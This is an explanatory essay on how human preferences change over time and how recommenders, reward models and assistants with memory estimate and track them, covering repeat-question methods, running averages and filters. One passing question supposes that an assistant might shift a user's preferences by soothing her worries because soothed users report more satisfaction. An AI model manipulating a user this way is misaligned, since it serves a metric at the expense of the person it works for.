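# Modelling changing human preferences in AI systems and disclosing the simplifications

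## How preferences change, and why AI systems treat them as fixed

A preference is a person's ranking of some options or outcomes above others, such as tea over coffee or a quiet job over a well-paid one. Many AI systems act on an estimate of what people prefer when they pick the next video, choose how to answer a question, or book an aisle seat. But preferences change, over decades or within an afternoon, and the systems themselves cause some of the change. Most systems nevertheless work from one simplified set of preferences and treat it as a fixed target. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, call this the static-preference assumption.

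### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. Liking jazz becomes a preference only when the person compares jazz with something else. The entry also distinguishes preferences, which are states of mind, from choices, which are actions. A raffle ticket holder can prefer one prize to another without ever getting to choose between them. Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so we have to infer preferences from evidence.

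Economists infer revealed preferences from people's choices and learn stated preferences by asking them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the weaknesses of both. People may misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Inferring preferences from choices has a deeper problem, because people do not always act on their preferences. Someone who eats biscuits every night may rank biscuits above health, or may rank health higher and keep failing to act on it. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by assuming something about how rational the person is.

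The two kinds of evidence do conflict in practice. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that the site's ranking put first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The ranking optimised for what users would react to, yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 715 American users of the same site, by then renamed X. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their self-stated values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that the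 ranking amplified correlated slightly negatively with them (−0.15). These correlations are modest, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was just above zero.

Philosophers add reflective preferences, which are what a person would prefer after careful thought, in a calm mood, with the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "ideally considered" preferences and says there seems to be no easy way to work out what they are. Franklin and colleagues add that someone has to prefer calm and full information over other conditions, and that some people feel their truest wishes surface when they are far from calm.

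A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as favouring one's calm wishes over one's heated ones. A person can want to want less junk food, or wish to be rid of a prejudice. People also care how their preferences come about. Someone might be glad to acquire a love of opera from a patient friend, but furious to learn that it came from subliminal advertising. Franklin and colleagues warn, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

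### How preferences change

The simplest cause of preference change is new information. A commuter who prefers the train hears that the line will close for repairs and switches to the bus. She still wants to arrive on time, but her beliefs about how to do so have changed. Some authors hold that all preference change works this way, with beliefs changing while basic wants stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several kinds of evidence against that view. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones. Adults remember favourite childhood activities that no longer appeal to them, and they don't attribute this to learning new facts about the activities. Self-restraint is also hard to make sense of unless a person's motives can really change.

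Passing states such as hunger change what people want for an hour or two. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* reviews research that links hunger to a preference for larger portions, richer food and whatever is available immediately. People also misjudge how long the state will last. *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences* gives the example of hungry shoppers who overspend in the supermarket because they expect to stay as hungry as they are now. In the experiment reported in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, participants favoured the less healthy food even after they had eaten, so hunger alone does not explain their choices. A system that observed only those choices would have trouble distinguishing the effects of hunger from lasting preferences.

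Preferences can also drift slowly, without any such trigger. Someone who loved crowded clubs at twenty may prefer dinner with a few friends at forty and be unable to say when that changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research that fits this pattern: adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, while older adults give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability.

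People also change their preferences on purpose. A coffee drinker gives up sugar for a month, even though he dislikes the taste at first, because he expects to like unsweetened coffee by the end. Other preferences change through what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which deeply change the person who has them. A woman who has always put her career first has a child and finds that the child matters more to her. Before the birth, she could not have consulted the preferences she would have afterward.

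How a helper should respond to a change in preferences depends partly on what caused it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences that change through learning are better informed than the ones they replace, which is a reason to follow the later ones. Drift and transformation don't provide that reason. For example, a new mother whose preferences have changed is not correcting a mistake she made when she was younger.

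### When choosing or asking shapes the preference

Making a choice can also change the preference that the choice is taken as evidence of. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes the standard experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise, and that of the rejected item tends to fall.

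For about fifty years psychologists took this result as proof that choosing changes preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe a serious flaw that Chen and Risen had found in the method. Ratings are imperfect measurements, so someone who gives two mugs the same score and then picks the blue one probably liked it slightly more all along. The second rating would therefore tend to favour the blue mug even if choosing had no effect. Kanwal and Tran read the later research as showing a real effect, strongest where the initial preference was weak or uncertain. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a jam tasting in which experimenters secretly swapped the jam that participants had chosen, and participants went on to justify a choice they had never made. They seem to have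 worked out what they liked from what they believed they had picked.

Asking people about their preferences can have the same influence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review the behavioural research in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They also pick A over B and then give B the higher score. The usual explanation is that people often have no settled ranking, so they form one when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Sometimes they have nothing to base one on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people were asked the same question months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

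People can still have real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept an answer as genuine if it stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, and predicts what the person does. But a designer cannot assume that asking a question doesn't affect the answer. An assistant that asks a new user "Do you like short answers?" may create the preference it then stores.

### How AI systems estimate what people want

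Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show each user. The platform logs what users do and trains a model to predict how each user will react to a new item. In April 2023, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. A recommender system weights its predictions, ranks the items and learns from the reactions that follow. When there is little data on a user, many systems use data from people with similar habits.

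A recorded reaction leaves out the reason for it. People reply to posts that delight them and to posts that enrage them, and both count as replies. Epstein and colleagues report that replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded and matched people's stated values less well than likes or reposts did. Yet X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2% chance of a reply outranks one with a 50% chance of a like, other things being equal. Angry replies may drive the mismatch in people's feeds, but this is still a hypothesis, and Epstein and colleagues ask for a causal test.

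Platforms gather some stated preferences through short surveys and "show less" buttons, but these play a minor part. The young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said that platforms keep using engagement measures because they suit the platforms' incentives, regardless of what users value.

The preferences used to train language models come mostly from people other than the user. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues think this probably works as intended when one answer is plainly better. They worry more about contested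 judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral, where annotators may have no settled view.

RLHF also leaves out users' own preferences and how preferences change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that annotators typically judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, rather than what they would want for themselves. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that alignment methods generally collect feedback in a single episode. If an annotator changes her mind in March, a dataset collected in January will still contain her earlier judgment.

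A personal assistant with memory looks better placed, since it deals with one person over a long period. It stores traces of past conversations, infers a profile from them and consults the profile when it next has to act. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the process into a formula for their simulations of such assistants:

new profile = (1 − λ) × old profile + λ × the user's current values

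The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 and the user's values shift abruptly, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the profile needs seven updates to get more than halfway to the new values and 22 to get nine-tenths of the way. A low λ leaves the profile out of date, while a high λ makes it follow every whim. No value of λ lets the assistant distinguish a bad week from a lasting change in values, because the formula contains nothing about why the values moved. The formula also assumes that the assistant receives the user's true values at every step. A real assistant has only what the user happened to say, perhaps months ago and perhaps under the influence of a temporary state such as hunger.

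### The reward function and the static-preference assumption

Most of these methods use a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number to represent what a person wants. In the standard form, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and the system looks for the actions that give the highest total reward over time. To estimate R from choices, researchers commonly assume that people are more likely to choose better options. One popular version makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 1, a person choosing between two options picks the one worth one unit more about 73% of the time.

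A reward function written as R(s, a) assumes static preferences because it has no input for the date or the person's state of mind. An evening of jazz gets the same reward this year and in ten years' time, so any change in behaviour has to be treated as noise. Suppose a listener picks jazz over folk 70% of the time in spring and 30% in autumn. A designer who pools equal amounts of data from both seasons will get 50% and wrongly conclude that the listener is indifferent, when they preferred jazz in spring and folk in autumn. Frequent retraining helps, but it only replaces one fixed target with another, and the system still plans as though its own actions could not change the target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the reward function for the person's changing state of mind, in a model called a dynamic reward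 MDP (DR-MDP).

Designers assume fixed preferences partly because data are limited. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms observe far fewer survey answers than clicks. Splitting those answers by month or by mood leaves very little data in each group. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics. A single reward function is compact, and it gives every possible course of action one total, so "best" has a definite meaning. Carroll and colleagues show that this can fail when the function may change, because the earlier and later versions can disagree so much that no course of action is best by both. They also attribute the assumption to the lack, until recently, of a clear formal language for stating the alternatives.

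Treating preferences as fixed also makes progress easier to measure. A team can report how often its model predicted the next click or the annotator's verdict, and show that this month's version beats last month's. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has widely dropped systems that use people's own ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well. This is a little circular, since behaviour was the standard they were judged by, but predicting behaviour gives a team a number to improve.

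Assuming that preferences are fixed is often harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who would rather align AI with the norms of a good assistant than with preferences as such, still find the assumption reasonable when a system deals with someone only briefly and the wider social setting matters little. Ordering groceries is one such case. The assumption is less safe when an assistant serves the same person for years, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food.

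Has Alice's preference changed, or is she just hungry? If it has changed, should the assistant follow the preference she held when she gave the instruction or the one she holds now? Did the assistant cause the change, for instance by soothing her health worries because soothed users report more satisfaction? What should it tell her about the preferences it has been acting on?

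## Telling a real change of preference from noise

Suppose Alice's assistant asks her the same 50 either-or questions about food in March and April, and nine of her answers differ. Noise alone could explain this, because people answer somewhat inconsistently even when their preferences stay the same. If Alice gives an untypical answer 10% of the time at random, her two answers to a question will differ whenever exactly one of them is untypical. The chance of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so the expected number of differing answers is nine out of 50.

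For any error rate e, the expected share of answers that disagree is 2e(1 − e). Nine disagreements is the average for 50 questions, but chance alone will usually produce between 4 and 14, so even 14 would be weak evidence that Alice's tastes had changed.

An error rate of 10% is realistic. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people repeat the same choice between risky options only about 75–85% of the time. If random error caused all of that inconsistency, the error rate e would be roughly 8–15%. But some of the inconsistency may arise because people are in a different state when they choose again, and we can't tell how much from the percentage alone.

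### Separating error from change

To tell real changes of preference from noise, psychologists who study gambling choices ask each question twice in the same session, usually with other questions in between, and then again in later sessions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences may change between blocks of questions but stay fixed within a block, so any reversal within a block is an error.

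Suppose each question has two options and the error rate stays constant. Let D be the share of questions on which Alice disagrees with herself within a session, and c the chance that a true preference has flipped by the next session. Her disagreement between sessions should then be D + c(1 − 2D). If she disagrees with herself on 18% of questions within a session and on 24.4% between sessions, c is 0.064 / 0.64, or 10%. If both figures are 18%, there is no sign of change.

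The method's weak point is that it counts the effects of hunger or a bad mood as a "true" change of preference when they last a whole session. If Alice answers before lunch on Monday and after lunch on Thursday, she may seem to have new tastes in food. More sessions help, because the effects of hunger, unlike a lasting change, will come and go. Memory is a separate problem, because if Alice remembers her answer from ten minutes ago and repeats it, D comes out too low and c too high.

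*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023) proposes a model in which true preferences wander over time and random error affects each answer. If preferences drift slowly in this way, a person's answers should differ more between two sessions far apart than between two close together. Constant random error alone would produce as much disagreement after an hour as after a month.

Telling a real change of preference from noise takes many answers. According to *Individual true and error model* (2020), experiments of this kind often need several sessions of an hour or more, especially when the aim is to analyse one individual. Few people would spend that long answering questions for a shopping assistant.

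### Repeated choices between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* used repeated questions to study a moral decision. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

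Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Just 132 people completed all five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

One of the study's two measures of change is response stability, the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question.

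Error rates of 6–20% could produce that whole range without any change of preference. A person with fixed preferences and a 10% error rate departs from their usual answer about 10% of the time, but two of their answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. Comparing repeats from the same session with repeats from different days would separate error from change, but the measure pools them. *Moral Change or Noise?* links to its data, so other researchers could make that comparison.

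Participants were less consistent on difficult questions, where the two patients were nearly equal according to the person's own apparent priorities. They were also less consistent if they weighed more facts, and somewhat less consistent if they took longer. The study concludes that the instability is more than random noise. I think the difficulty result, at least, doesn't support that conclusion, because ordinary noise would produce the same pattern. Under the choice rule from the previous section with β set to 1, a person with fixed priorities who values one patient two units more than the other picks that patient 88% of the time and reverses on about 21% of repeats. If the gap is only 0.2 units, the same person picks the higher-valued patient 55% of the time and reverses on nearly half of repeats.

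A single error rate for all questions is therefore not enough. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the kidney experiment with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, response stability was at least 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed and 86–88% on contested pairs. A 5% rate of untypical answers would be surprising only on the pairs where nearly everyone agreed.

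Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Untypical answers to the contested pairs also took longer than typical ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 seconds on one pair, for example), so people seem to have been hesitating over close calls.

### Comparing models from different sessions

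Model stability, the other measure in *Moral Change or Noise?*, uses all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimates how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choice in 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

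Model stability measures how much two models agree beyond chance, with a score of 1 meaning that they always agree. If they agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. This measure can reveal a change that would not show up in six repeated questions, such as a person starting to care more about waiting time.

Model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, which is what preference drift should produce. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the gap explains very little of the variation between pairs of sessions.

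Models fitted to different sessions also differ because 60 answers is a small sample. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a participant who perfectly follows a fixed rule, such as always favouring whoever has waited longest and breaking ties in a set order. Models fitted to this participant's answers from each session agreed on only 88–90% of comparisons on average. For real people the figure was 80–85%. Most of the apparent change between sessions was therefore an artefact of fitting models to small samples, leaving only about six to nine percentage points unexplained. Some of that remainder must be ordinary error, since the simulated participant never made a mistake. A fairer comparison would give the simulated participant the same error rate as a real one.

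*Moral Change or Noise?* also divided its participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on each measure. A median split classes about half of the participants as unsteady no matter how steady they are overall, so the group sizes can't be used to estimate how common instability is.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
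|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important fact |
| Steady | Different | 49 | The same trend, but starting from a wider mix of facts |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Weighed the most facts and kept changing their weights |

People who came to rely on one fact may have worked out what matters most to them, or they may have been tired of reading about kidney patients. The people who kept changing their weights may have been reconsidering, or may never have had a settled view. They spent less time on each question than the 55 people in the group above them, which is consistent with carelessness but doesn't prove it. *Moral Change or Noise?* accepts that choices alone, however many, cannot settle this, because they don't include the person's reasons.

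The instability made people's answers harder to predict. For neural networks that were each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher in the group of 153 than in the group of 147. For GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Random noise would be enough to cause these gaps, since random answers can't be predicted.

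A better sign of change is that a model's predictions get worse as more time passes after training. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the group of 153, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. A constant amount of noise would not cause this rise, but growing boredom might, because bored people answer more carelessly. The study also can't show how preferences change over months or years, because even the people who completed five sessions took only about eight days on average.

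### Ratings before and after life events

A survey by Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, covers a longer period and more ordinary preferences. They ran it to make the simulated users in a test of AI models more realistic. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, including spicy food, exercise, crowds, risk and competitive environments.

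In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, and named and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. By this standard, 17.5% of 470 experiences changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average.

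The share of events that count as a preference change depends heavily on the threshold. It is 69.6% with a minimum move of one point, 45.7% with two, and 6.6% with four. A three-point threshold is sensible for finding large shifts, since a person can easily rate the same liking for spicy food 5 one week and 6 the next. But it will miss someone whose tastes change a little every month.

The 17.5% figure has no comparison group of people who didn't experience an event. Suppose each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more for unrelated reasons. If those moves were independent, two or more of the six ratings would move that much after about 18% of events by chance alone. Thirteen percent may well be too high for such large moves, but the published figure can't rule it out. Li and colleagues excluded delayed and cancelled events from their estimate. Ratings from before and after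 cancelled events would show how often large shifts occur anyway, though a cancelled holiday can also change a person's mood.

The participants had also picked preferences that they thought the event might affect. Someone who expects a hiking trip to make her love the outdoors may give a higher rating afterward partly because she expected to. The participants were also an unusual group, since all but one or two were under 40 and 139 of the 160 reported working in data annotation or AI training.

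Participants also predicted their own future ratings, up to 12 weeks ahead. These forecasts could show whether people underestimate how much their tastes will change, an error economists call projection bias. The appendix to *HorizonBench* explains how to run this test but gives no result, so how well the participants predicted their own changes is still unknown. If people forecast well, an assistant could ask them which of their preferences are likely to change soon.

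From the third survey onward, participants could explain in writing why a rating differed from their forecast by two points or more. These explanations might help to separate considered changes from passing ones. The 17.5% figure does not distinguish between someone who thought hard about a new job and someone who was in a bad mood on survey day.

### Trends in clicks and skips

Most platforms would have to look for changes of preference in their records of what people did. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than a million social media interactions from a 30-day period and extracted 1,554 trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content. In 77% of trajectories, the user kept coming back to the category. In 13% engagement faded, in 8% it grew into a new interest, and in 1% it spiked briefly.

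Engagement is weak evidence of preference, so this finding does not show that about a fifth of preferences change in a month. Nearly 64% of the recorded interactions were skips. A user may skip a cookery video because she dislikes cooking, because her bus has arrived, or because she watched a similar one a minute ago. Jiang and colleagues therefore never infer a dislike from a single skip. They accept a lasting preference only after it scores 20 points from explicit reactions, such as likes, or 50 from implicit ones, such as watching to the end. An explicit reaction earns one point and an implicit one half a point, so it would take 100 implicit reactions to reach the threshold without explicit ones.

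Changes in the feed can also look like changes in the user's preferences. Suppose someone likes 5% of the dog videos she sees. If the platform shows her 100 in the first week and 200 in the second, her likes will rise from five to ten while her interest in dogs stays the same. An analyst should at least compare the rate of likes per video shown. Even the rate can mislead if the second week's videos were more entertaining.

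The dataset is also limited by how it protects privacy. The makers of the underlying data pooled the histories of about ten people with similar interests and drew synthetic "users" from each pool, so a user does not correspond to one person. An apparent loss of interest in running may therefore mean that a runner in the pool supplied more of the early events than the later ones. The analysis also covers only sustained trajectories, so the 77% probably overstates how long interests last in general. The analysis is more useful as a list of patterns that a system should be able to handle than as an estimate of how often people change their minds.

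### A procedure for checking

A team that wants to know whether its users' preferences have changed can combine the better parts of these designs.

1. Repeat some questions. Choose a dozen or more that affect what the system does, and include both easy choices and close ones. Ask each question twice per session, with other questions in between and the options in a different order. Hold at least three sessions at different times of day, so that a temporary swing has a chance to reverse.

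2. Estimate the noise. Work out the disagreement within sessions, separately for easy and close questions, and look for extra disagreement between sessions. Where possible, do this for each person. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, individual response stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, so an average error rate could be badly wrong for a particular user.

3. Compare models by period. Fit one model to the spring's answers and another to the autumn's. Then simulate a user whose preferences never change but who makes errors at the measured rate, and fit models to that user's answers in the same way. Real change should make the two real models disagree more than the simulated ones do. The spring model should also predict worse and worse as time passes.

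4. Ask the person why. Show them the two answers that conflict and ask whether something has changed, whether it was a close call, or whether one answer was a mistake.

An assistant in daily use can't put its user through all of this, but it can wait for a second piece of evidence before it overwrites a stored preference. Suppose 5% of Alice's food preferences flip from one month to the next, and she gives an untypical answer 10% of the time. After one answer that contradicts the stored preference, the chance that it has really flipped is 32%. After two such answers it is 81%, as long as the errors are independent. Errors in two answers given on the same hungry evening would not be independent, so the assistant should ask again on another day.

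People's explanations need checking too. The participants who completed all five sessions of *Moral Change or Noise?* scored how much each fact had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers gave scores that least closely matched the models fitted to their answers, apparently because they relied on a few facts and reported using more. The difference between groups was borderline significant and did not appear when participants ranked the facts. But the result is consistent with the jam study, in which tasters justified a choice they had never made. If Alice says that she has gone back to fast food because her health has improved, the assistant can check whether her other food choices have changed as well, and whether she gives the same answer next week. If she says it was a close call, the assistant should stop treating either option as her settled preference.

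## Building a model of preferences that changes with time

Suppose Alice's assistant has repeated its questions, allowed for mistakes in her answers, and found that her liking for spicy food really is changing. It still has to decide how much of her history to use. Her old answers may describe tastes she no longer has, but they are most of what the assistant knows about her.

### Giving recent evidence more weight

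The simplest way to follow a changing preference is the running average that Tomašev and colleagues used in their simulations. With M for the stored estimate, V for the newest observation and r for the learning rate, it is:

M(t+1) = (1 − r) × M(t) + r × V(t)

Each observation loses a fraction r of its weight at every later step. If r is 0.1, the seven newest observations carry just over half of the total weight.

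Suppose Alice rates spicy food once a week on a ten-point scale, and her true liking rises by v = 0.05 points a week. Each update closes a fraction r of the gap between the estimate and her true liking, which then rises by v before the next update. The gap stops growing once r × gap equals v, so the estimate settles v/r points behind.

Her ratings also contain random error. If the errors are independent and have variance s², an error that is k steps old adds r²(1 − r)^(2k) × s² to the variance of the estimate. These contributions add up to s² × r/(2 − r).

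| r | Lag in points | Lag in weeks | Variance from noise | Lag² + variance, if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.053 s² | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.111 s² | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.333 s² | 0.34 |

Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the lag five times smaller and the noise variance more than six times larger. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point (s = 1), these two values of r do about equally badly, and r = 0.2 beats both. With steadier ratings (s = 0.5), r = 0.5 is much better than r = 0.1, and with more erratic ratings (s = 2) it is much worse. To choose r well, a designer therefore needs some idea of how noisy the answers are and how fast the preference changes. The designer can estimate the noise by repeating questions.

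A sliding window, which keeps the last L observations and drops the rest, has the same problem. *BECON* (2026), which deals with a user whose priorities among several goals drift, puts an upper limit on the average error of roughly

A/√L + ρL/√2

where A reflects the noise and ρ the speed of drift. The best window length is proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3). If preferences start to drift eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and the limit on the error doubles even with that shorter window. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) adds that it matters how the designer measures drift. Someone who counts only the drift that affects the best-fitting model, instead of every difference between old and new data, can justify a longer memory when drift is slow.

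Recency weighting tends to fail when updates arrive in bursts. If Alice clicks on 40 takeaway menus in one hungry afternoon and the system updates after every click with r = 0.1, all earlier data is left with a combined weight of 1.5%. A single rate is also wrong for a person whose taste in music changes every month but whose dislike of crowds stays the same.

### A hidden state that drifts

A hidden-state model keeps the true preference separate from the evidence about it. In its simplest form it has two equations:

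θ(t) = θ(t−1) + u(t)

y(t) = θ(t) + e(t)

θ is the true preference, which nobody observes, and y is an observation such as a rating. The preference drifts by a random step u with variance q, and e is an observation error with variance R. The standard way to estimate θ is the Kalman filter, which stores a best estimate m and its uncertainty P and repeats three steps:

1. Add q to P, because the preference may have moved since the last observation.
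2. Calculate the gain, K = P/(P + R), which is the share of the next surprise to accept.
3. Move m by K × (y − m), and multiply P by (1 − K).

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) notes that this is the best possible filter when the noise follows a bell curve and the model is correct, and that under standard conditions the gain quickly settles to a constant. After that, the filter is the running average with r = K. In this simple model, the settled gain satisfies K²/(1 − K) = q/R. The right rate is therefore 0.1 if the variance of the weekly drift is about one ninetieth of the noise variance, and 0.5 if it is half the noise variance.

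The filter is more useful when the observations are irregular. Suppose the gain has settled at 0.1 and Alice then stops using the assistant for 30 weeks. With no new ratings, the filter only adds q to its variance each week, so her first rating after the break gets a weight of about 30%. The afternoon of 40 clicks also distorts the estimate less. The filter allows for almost no drift between clicks because they are so close together, and the old estimate keeps a weight of about 20%. That is still too little, because the filter treats 40 clicks by one hungry person as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

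The usual equations, as in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), assume that q and R are known. For a real user, a designer has to estimate them, and an error in q brings back the original trade-off, since the model lags if q is too small and follows noise if q is too large. The equations also assume that preferences change in many small steps with no particular direction. If Alice's liking rises steadily, the filter lags behind, as the running average does. If she becomes a vegetarian overnight, the filter at first treats her new orders mostly as noise.

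### Sudden switches

A regime-switching model assumes that the person is always in one of a few states, or regimes, such as meat-eater or vegetarian, with a small chance of moving between them. It updates the probability of each regime after every observation. The previous section used a small model of this kind to judge whether a contradictory answer meant that a stored preference had flipped. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025) combines regime switching with a Kalman filter whose settings depend on both the person and the regime. These models depend on the designer listing the right regimes. If Alice starts eating fish but not meat, a two-state model will switch between meat-eater and vegetarian, though neither describes her.

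A changepoint detector doesn't need such a list. It raises an alarm when recent data no longer fit the old pattern. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) explains that a detector's designer has to trade false alarms against delay. Suppose Alice gives an untypical answer 10% of the time and the alarm needs two answers in a row that contradict the old pattern. Any given pair of answers will set it off by chance one time in 100. Requiring three in a row reduces that to one in 1,000, but then the alarm can't sound until the third answer after a real reversal, and 27% of the time it will take longer.

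*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* also points out that observation alone cannot reveal some hidden changes, however much data there is. A music service that stopped playing jazz to a listener two years ago will not find out that she has come to like it unless it plays her some.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to experiment. It starts from the observation that people usually change only some of their preferences. A user who used to want short answers and now wants long ones still wants them to be accurate. Sliding windows and discounting discard what the system had learned about both accuracy and length, so it has to learn both again.

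PEARL picks one answer from several candidates and learns only from the user's reaction to that answer. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user, with 70% of the weight on the newest error. When an error is larger than the average, PEARL raises its uncertainty estimate only for answers with similar features. It then tries uncertain answers more often for that user until its predictions improve.

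Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, and added the preference changes artificially. At a moderate level of drift, a model that stopped learning before the change did worse than random choice (0.480 against 0.537). PEARL scored four percentage points higher than a system that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating, and three to ten points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as that system.

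The paper describes PEARL as detecting a shift within one interaction. This only means that one large error can raise the running average, and an accidental click can do that too. PEARL increases its uncertainty after roughly 40% of interactions, so it must be reacting to many ordinary errors as well as to real switches. Mistaken reactions do fairly little harm here, since the user sees a few answers they like less, but they would do more harm in a system that made purchases.

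### Recording the direction of change

A lifelong runner and a beginner may buy the same running shoes this month. A model that stores only current tastes would recommend the same things to both. Earlier recommender systems used the order and timing of purchases, but most still compressed each user's history into one summary.

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) also tries to store the direction of change. It divides a person's history into months and uses a language model to turn each month into a vector, a list of numbers that represents that month's content. It subtracts the previous month's vector from the latest one to get a direction, and predicts the next vector. It then combines the direction and the prediction with a summary of current tastes. During training, a penalty discourages changes of direction from one month to the next.

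Bae tested MEMOIR on 99,355 Amazon customers who had bought electronics or clothing. Overall, it tied with UniSRec, a 2022 system that does not model the direction of change. MEMOIR scored 0.0643 and UniSRec 0.0641 on a measure that is higher when the person's next purchase is nearer the top of the list. UniSRec had the next purchase in its top ten more often (11.8% of the time, against 10.8% for MEMOIR).

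The direction of change doesn't seem to explain what MEMOIR does well. When Bae removed the training penalty on changes of direction, the score was 0.0644, and without the division into months it fell only to 0.0633. MEMOIR ranked purchases better than UniSRec for the quarter of customers whose purchases changed most and the quarter whose purchases changed least, but Bae has no explanation for this pattern. Seasonal tastes are a known weakness, since someone who buys coats in autumn and sandals in spring keeps reversing direction.

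Bae also argues that drift is pervasive, because the typical customer buys only new items in every month in which they buy anything. But the drift score counts any change in purchases as a change in preference. Someone who buys a kettle in March and a raincoat in April gets a high score, even though her preferences haven't changed and she just doesn't need a second kettle.

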